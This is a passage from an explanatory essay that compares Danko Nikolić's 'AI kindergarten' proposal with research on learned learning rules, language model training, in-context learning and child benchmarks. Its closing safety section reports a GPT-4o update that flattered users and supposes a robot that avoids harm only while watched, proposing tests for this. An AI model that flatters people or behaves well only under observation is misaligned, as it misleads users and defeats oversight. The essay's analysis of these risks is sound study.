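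These genomes mostly pass on skills, whereas Nikolić wants a genome that passes on ways of learning. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead of ordinary ones but then improved along the same curve. A genome from the digits task slowed learning on pictures of clothing. The genome from the photographs transferred better to images of house numbers, where it helped as much as the full set of weights with 92 times fewer parameters. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest adding learning rules to the genome in future work.

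Zador's proposal also differs from Nikolić's in the size of the genome. In 2016 Nikolić expected learning rules to take up most of a machine's memory, whereas Zador's argument depends on their taking up very little. Nikolić's later remark that human DNA fits into less than a gigabyte brings him closer to Zador, as does his plan for many specialised modules. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) notes that evolution can duplicate a module and adapt the copy to a new use, so a machine genome would not need to describe each module from scratch.

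In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed automating the search for learning rules, in a plan he called "AI-generating algorithms." One process would search for network architectures, another would search for learning algorithms, and a third would invent environments to learn in. Clune pointed to evolution as proof that a simple outer process can produce general intelligence. Like Nikolić, he accepted that copying evolution directly would require too much computation, but he expected researchers to find shortcuts. His environments, like Nikolić's lessons, would become harder as the learners improved, but no human would have to teach in them.

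Google DeepMind has since built a working search for learning algorithms and used it to discover a rule for reinforcement learning. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes the method. The rule is a neural network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines the error that the agent should reduce. Its weights are random at first, so agents that follow it change more or less at random. A large population of agents then uses the same rule, each in its own environment. The search calculates which small changes to the rule would have made the agents perform better, applies them, and repeats.

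The team discovered a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games. It then used the resulting rule to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. For a second version, Disco103, the team added both sets to the search. It also tested both versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks, and the search produced better rules when it used a larger and more varied set of environments. This was a large advance on the earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which discovered its rule in toy environments and achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari.

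Disco103 is closer to Nikolić's machine genome than his own guided transfer learning is, because it is a new learning rule, while guided transfer learning adjusts an existing one. It also supports his view that good rules may be too complicated for people to write as equations. But the search that found the rule had no human teachers, and it used gradients to work out how to change the rule instead of relying on blind trial and error, as evolution does. This method suits games well because they can be scored automatically and played many times. It is less clear how to score conversation or good manners, so human teachers might still be useful for such skills.

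By Nikolić's way of counting, the search has three levels of adaptation: the outer process changes the rule, the rule changes the agent's network, and the network acts. Once the search ends, the rule stays fixed, so a new agent has only the last two levels.

### From the human record to experience

The most successful approach so far is to train a large language model, which first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. People then compare its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Later, the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs, and training reinforces whatever worked. Engineers supply the learning algorithm, and the model needs no body.

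Language model training and the AI kindergarten both treat human behaviour as a source of knowledge. Nikolić believes that a teacher's reactions reflect what evolution stored in human genes. If he is right, people's books and conversations should reflect it too. Books cannot respond to what a particular machine has just done, but teachers can, and so can the people who compare a model's answers. Those people's judgements serve to correct the model's behaviour, whereas Nikolić would use teachers' judgements to revise how the machine learns.

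David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI should rely much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things but probably cannot take it far beyond human ability, because new theorems and inventions are not in the existing record. Human raters also limit a machine, because they judge an action before anyone knows its consequences and may reject a strategy that is better than it looks. A machine trained on the beliefs of 1,000 years ago, they write, might have explained physical problems in religious terms. It would have had to run experiments to discover its mistake.

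Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more from experience, by trying to prove statements and having a computer check the attempts. This is strong evidence for learning from experience in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but much of life has no equivalent check.

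Silver and Sutton propose to use measurable results instead, such as exam marks for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a fitness coach. A separate neural network would choose and combine these signals according to the user's goal, and adjust its choice if the user was dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. People can also provide experience by reporting results, as when a diner says that a cake tasted good. An expert who approves the recipe is only predicting the result. By this standard, a kindergarten teacher who reacts naturally to a robot gives it experience, much as an owner does with a dog. But Nikolić wants those reactions to transfer human learning rules, and Silver and Sutton would expect a machine that relied on teachers' reactions alone to stop near the human level.

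Both researchers have since started companies to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that Silver's company, worth $5 billion, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the discovered learning rules, is one of its cofounders. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

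Sutton's aims overlap with Nikolić's, but the two disagree about how to cure forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. This would fix the learning algorithm without adding the fast middle level that Nikolić considers essential. The experiments on the method that Sutton and colleagues published in 2024 mainly showed that a network could keep learning new tasks, which is different from remembering old ones.

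Nikolić replies that reinforcement learning has only two adaptive levels, however much experience it uses. In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he grants that scaling up such systems works to some degree but complains of a "Brute Force Zeitgeist" in which companies keep adding data, memory and computing power. He expects costs to grow astronomically and doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can become profitable in the long run.

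Ordinary reinforcement learning has two levels of adaptation, but Silver and Sutton's plan arguably has a third, since the network that defines the reward also adapts to feedback. This is still not the fast middle level Nikolić has in mind, because it only changes what the system learns to pursue. The kindergarten might also be expensive. If teachers earned $20,000 a year, employing a million of them for 20 years would cost $400 billion, and a thousand would cost $400 million. Nikolić would need to show that a small kindergarten is enough, or that people would teach for free.

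| Approach | Source of the learning rules | Source of feedback | Need for a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kindergarten | Machines search for them, guided by human behaviour | Teachers, other robots and "dreams" | Yes, a robot |
| Child machines and developmental robotics | Engineers | Teachers, surroundings and the machine's own curiosity | Usually, real or simulated; Turing thought not |
| Compression and automated search | Engineers for the genomic bottleneck; an outer search for Disco57 and Disco103 | Labelled examples and game scores | No, though some tasks simulate one |
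| Large-scale training | Engineers | Human text, human preferences and the results of actions | No |

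## Where the proposals disagree and what the evidence shows

Nikolić's proposal conflicts with the others on four points: whether machines need another designed level of adaptation, whether people's behaviour can reveal what evolution stored in their genes, whether machines need human teachers and bodies, and whether a good upbringing makes them safe. Nobody has run an AI kindergarten, so most of the evidence comes from systems trained in other ways.

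### Does AI need another level of adaptation?

In his 2016 article, Nikolić showed readers a few simple shapes and asked whether they could see a car. He wrote that a child who has played with a single toy car can see it, and can then see a truck or a train in similar pictures, or reinterpret the car as a table with two chairs. Nikolić thought that an AI trained only on photographs of cars would be "hopeless" at this, because it learns to associate images with labels and does not understand where the wheels and the cargo go.

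He was right about many systems. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned to match pictures with captions, mostly from natural images. According to *TRACE* (2026), CLIP did little better than chance on tangrams, silhouettes made from seven flat pieces. *SceneGram* (2025) placed tangrams in different scenes and found that people could see the same shape as a crab, a sink or a spaceship. The language models it tested did not show the same variety.

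However, machines can change their interpretation of a picture. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed the duck-rabbit drawing to LLaVA, a family of models that take images and text. Visual cues and verbal hints shifted the models' answers much as they shift people's. The same happened with synthetic ambiguous images, which the models could not have memorised.

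Newer models have closed much of the remaining gap. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or matching an object with its shadow. In January 2026 the best model solved 49.7%, which was below the average for six-year-olds and far below the adult average of 94.1%. In August Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported 65.7% for a much smaller model, or 85.6% when it could also write and run code. The previous model of the same size had scored 28.9%.

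Some weaknesses lasted longer. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The models did well on vocabulary but scored close to chance on mental rotation, which required recognising a shape after it had been turned. The best models it tested are now several versions old.

Today's best models also learn new rules from very few examples. In ARC-AGI-2, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games without instructions, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

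Before the test, these models have been exposed to far more information than a child has. In his 2024 paper, Nikolić put the difference in exposure to language at more than a million to one, which is probably too high. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million, and a model trained on 15 trillion words has been exposed to about 100,000 times as many.

A third level may not be necessary to narrow this gap. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained an ordinary neural network on 868 hours of video from cameras that 34 young children wore. The network received one frame and a tenth of the next and had to fill in the rest, which forced it to learn which parts of a scene move together. Without further training, it could judge with over 90% accuracy which of two points was farther away, and it could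 outline objects about as well as several systems trained on labelled images. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child worked nearly as well on most tasks. The study shows that a better training task can greatly reduce the amount of data a two-level system needs, though it did not test anything like the toy car.

In-context learning, which leaves a language model's stored weights unchanged, may also already provide a third level. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analysed how this works in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer mixes in information from the context and passes the result to a second network. Changing this second network's input has the same effect as keeping the input and changing the weights. For example, a weight of 2 turns an input of 3 into an output of 6. If the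 context raises the input to 6, the output becomes 12, which a weight of 4 would have produced from the original input.

For a whole layer with weights W, the equivalent change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the attention layer's output without the context and a′ its output with the context. The computer never makes this change, and the formula holds even for an untrained network, so the equivalence alone does not show that a model is learning. But when the team gave transformers simple regression tasks, the implied changes closely followed those that ordinary training on the same examples would have made.

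In-context learning seems to meet Nikolić's definition of a traverse, since it applies general knowledge to a particular situation and produces something more specific. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluded that it is more about identifying a task than learning one. This fits well with anapoiesis, Nikolić's fast process, which also rebuilds knowledge from long-term memory. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a similar account, in which pre-training selects a general method and a few examples then determine which algorithm the task needs. Models can sometimes go beyond the tasks they know. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a model trained on 16 tasks could handle new ones for a time, before it memorised the 16.

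The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this temporary knowledge matters a great deal. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

Nikolić could reply that a language model in use lacks a different level, the slow one. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares such models to people who cannot form new long-term memories, like H.M., the patient Nikolić discusses. During training, a language model has three traverses: the learning algorithm shapes the weights, the weights and the context produce a temporary state, and that state produces the answer. Once training stops, only the last two remain. Behrouz and colleagues therefore designed a system with memories that change at different speeds, and they report promising results in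 continual learning. So designed levels may well be useful, even if large models can do without them on many tests.

Nikolić has changed his position somewhat since 2016. In the 2024 paper he called pre-training probably the simplest form of strong learning. He also accepted that a trained model can recognise a zebra it has never seen if someone tells it that zebras look like striped horses, which is similar to seeing a car in a few shapes. But in *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research* he still argues that a third level is missing.

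A fair test would train two networks of the same size, one with stateful gates and one without, on the same data and then test both on a long series of new tasks. Nikolić would have good evidence for his third level if the network with gates learned from fewer examples and forgot less while using the same amount of computation.

### Can behaviour reveal what genes store?

The philosopher Oisín Deery shares Nikolić's view that AI needs an equivalent of what evolution gave animals, but argued in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* (2020) that it is unclear how anyone could provide one. Nikolić proposes to "steal" the knowledge from biology through the behaviour of human teachers. This is difficult because different learning rules can produce the same behaviour.

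Suppose two robots estimate a quantity from a series of measurements. One averages all the measurements so far. The other starts from the first measurement and then moves its estimate halfway towards each new one. After measurements of 4 and 8, both robots estimate 6. If the next measurement is 12, the first robot estimates 8 and the second estimates 9. A teacher who stopped after two measurements could not tell which rule a robot was using.

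Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an observer cannot infer what people want from their behaviour without further assumptions. A person's actions depend on both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose, and watching more games does not help if both explanations predict the same moves. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because some absurd explanations, such as that people plan perfectly and want to do exactly what they do, are about as simple as the sensible ones.

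The theorem is about preferences, so it applies to learning rules only by analogy, but behaviour similarly depends on both learning rules and experience. The network that Aw and colleagues trained learned something about how objects behave from video, although some psychologists have argued that babies are born with this knowledge. A habit that all teachers share might likewise come from living in the same physical world rather than from their genes.

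Nikolić's plan does not need the original rules, however. The machine has to find its own rules for producing the behaviour that teachers want, so an equivalent genome would be enough. For example, a robot that stores every measurement and averages them on request gives the same answers as one that keeps a running average, so the kindergarten could produce either. But the rules must also be equivalent in situations that nobody taught, because a genome's purpose is to cope with new situations. More varied lessons would rule out more of the wrong rules.

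Adult teachers may also be the wrong people to copy, because they mostly display finished skills, and a learning rule is easiest to see in someone who is still learning. Records of children's mistakes might help reveal such rules. Tan and colleagues found that on several tasks the smallest models made errors more like those of less able children, while larger models matched more able ones. Researchers could make the same comparison to check whether a robot's errors change with experience as a child's do.

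A simulation could test the idea cheaply. Researchers would build artificial teachers with known learning rules, have them teach artificial pupils, and give both groups new tasks. If the pupils learned those tasks as quickly as their teachers, the method would have transferred something equivalent to the teachers' rules. If the method failed even in this simple case, it would be unlikely to work with human teachers.

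### Are human teachers and bodies necessary?

The kindergarten would need a great deal of teaching. If each robot required the 20 years that Nikolić allowed for reaching adult intelligence, with one teacher present for 12 hours a day, it would need 20 × 365 × 12 = 87,600 hours of teaching. For 1,000 robots, that is about 88 million hours, or nearly 2,200 full-time teachers each working 2,000 hours a year for 20 years. At $10 an hour, they would cost $876 million.

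This would pay for only one generation. Ten generations would cost almost $9 billion, which a large AI company could afford, but they would take 200 years. If teachers could judge a genome after a single week, the same 88 million hours would cover more than 1,000 generations. But these generations would be selected only for what a robot can learn in its first week, and Nikolić would have to rely on dreams for everything later.

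Other researchers have built useful robots with much less teaching. In 2025, Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini Robotics model partly on thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating robots remotely. After extra training on each task, the model could fold an origami fox and pack a lunch box.

A model can also learn much of what a robot needs to know without a body. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model that had learned from images and text on the web and training it further on robot demonstrations. When researchers asked for an improvised hammer, RT-2 picked up a rock, although no demonstration had taught it to. It still could not make kinds of movement that were missing from the demonstrations.

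The children's videos provide similar evidence about teachers, since the network learned from them without any instruction. It did benefit from bodies indirectly, because it learned from video recorded as the children wearing the cameras chose where to look, walked around and picked things up.

Nikolić's best reply is that robots lack the robustness of animals. He told Emerj that a robot left in the jungle for two years would become a pile of rust, while mice left there would probably multiply. A laboratory table is a much easier place for a robot to work, because researchers can foresee most of what will happen there. But the comparison is a little unfair, because mice survive partly by healing, finding food and reproducing, and no teacher could give a robot those abilities.

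Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving each the same number of human hours. One group of robots would start with a pre-trained model and receive demonstrations, while the other would go through a kindergarten. Both groups would then work in homes they had never seen. The kindergarten would be the better use of those hours if its robots needed less help to adapt.

### Does a good upbringing make AI safe?

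In 2015 Nikolić wrote that the AI kindergarten "by its very nature, produces safe AI." Because people would give feedback at every stage, he expected the machines to develop exactly the instincts their creators wanted. He compared this to breeding friendly dogs from wolves, and thought the machine genome would contain an even deeper instinct against harming people. In 2016 he added that the content of the training completely determines what a machine becomes, so people alone would decide whether it obeyed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human.

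Dogs are weak support for a guarantee. People have bred them for thousands of years, and they still bite millions of people every year.

People's feedback also shapes language models, which are a more recent example of its risks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and concluded that these had probably made the problem worse. Such feedback rewards a model for pleasing people, even when that doesn't serve them well.

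This case is only indirectly relevant to the AI kindergarten, because language models receive most of their human feedback after learning from a vast amount of text. Kindergarten robots would receive feedback from their first movements onward, and it would shape their learning rules as well as their behaviour, so good habits might become more firmly ingrained.

Even so, the kindergarten could run into the same problem, since its robots would also learn to do whatever pleased their teachers. They would do much of their learning in dreams, where their actions harm nobody, so they would have to recognise when an action had real consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies. A robot that never hits a child may have an instinct against causing harm, or it may have learned that teachers are watching. Both robots would pass the same lessons, and nobody understands the machine genome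 well enough to tell them apart by reading it. Some of the millions of teachers would also teach bad habits, by accident or on purpose.

Researchers could test this on a small scale by secretly rewarding some robots for a harmful habit that appears only when no teacher is present. They could then see whether ordinary teachers notice the habit and can train it away.

Nikolić's second reason for confidence was that intelligence cannot bootstrap itself, because it has to learn from its environment. That principle doesn't limit how fast intelligence can increase, but he went further and wrote that higher levels of intelligence "can only be evolved", and that neither people nor machines can engineer them directly.

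AI already contributes to its own development. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and Google DeepMind's automated search has found learning rules that rival or beat those written by people. Human researchers still contribute a great deal. For example, they designed DeepMind's search method and chose the games it ran on.

Nikolić's argument shows that a machine needs feedback, but he assumes that much of it must come from people. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a counterexample, because GPT-6 Astra worked out their rules from how the games responded to its actions. Proof checkers can also correct a machine without human help, as can running a program to see whether it crashes.

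Much of AI research provides feedback of this kind, since a computer can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. Large experiments still take time and computing power, which may limit how fast a machine can improve itself. Nikolić's claim would fail if AI systems designed better successors without human ideas, each in less time than the last. If slow experiments or poor research judgement kept the pace steady, he would be right that there is no intelligence explosion but wrong that people have to supply the feedback.
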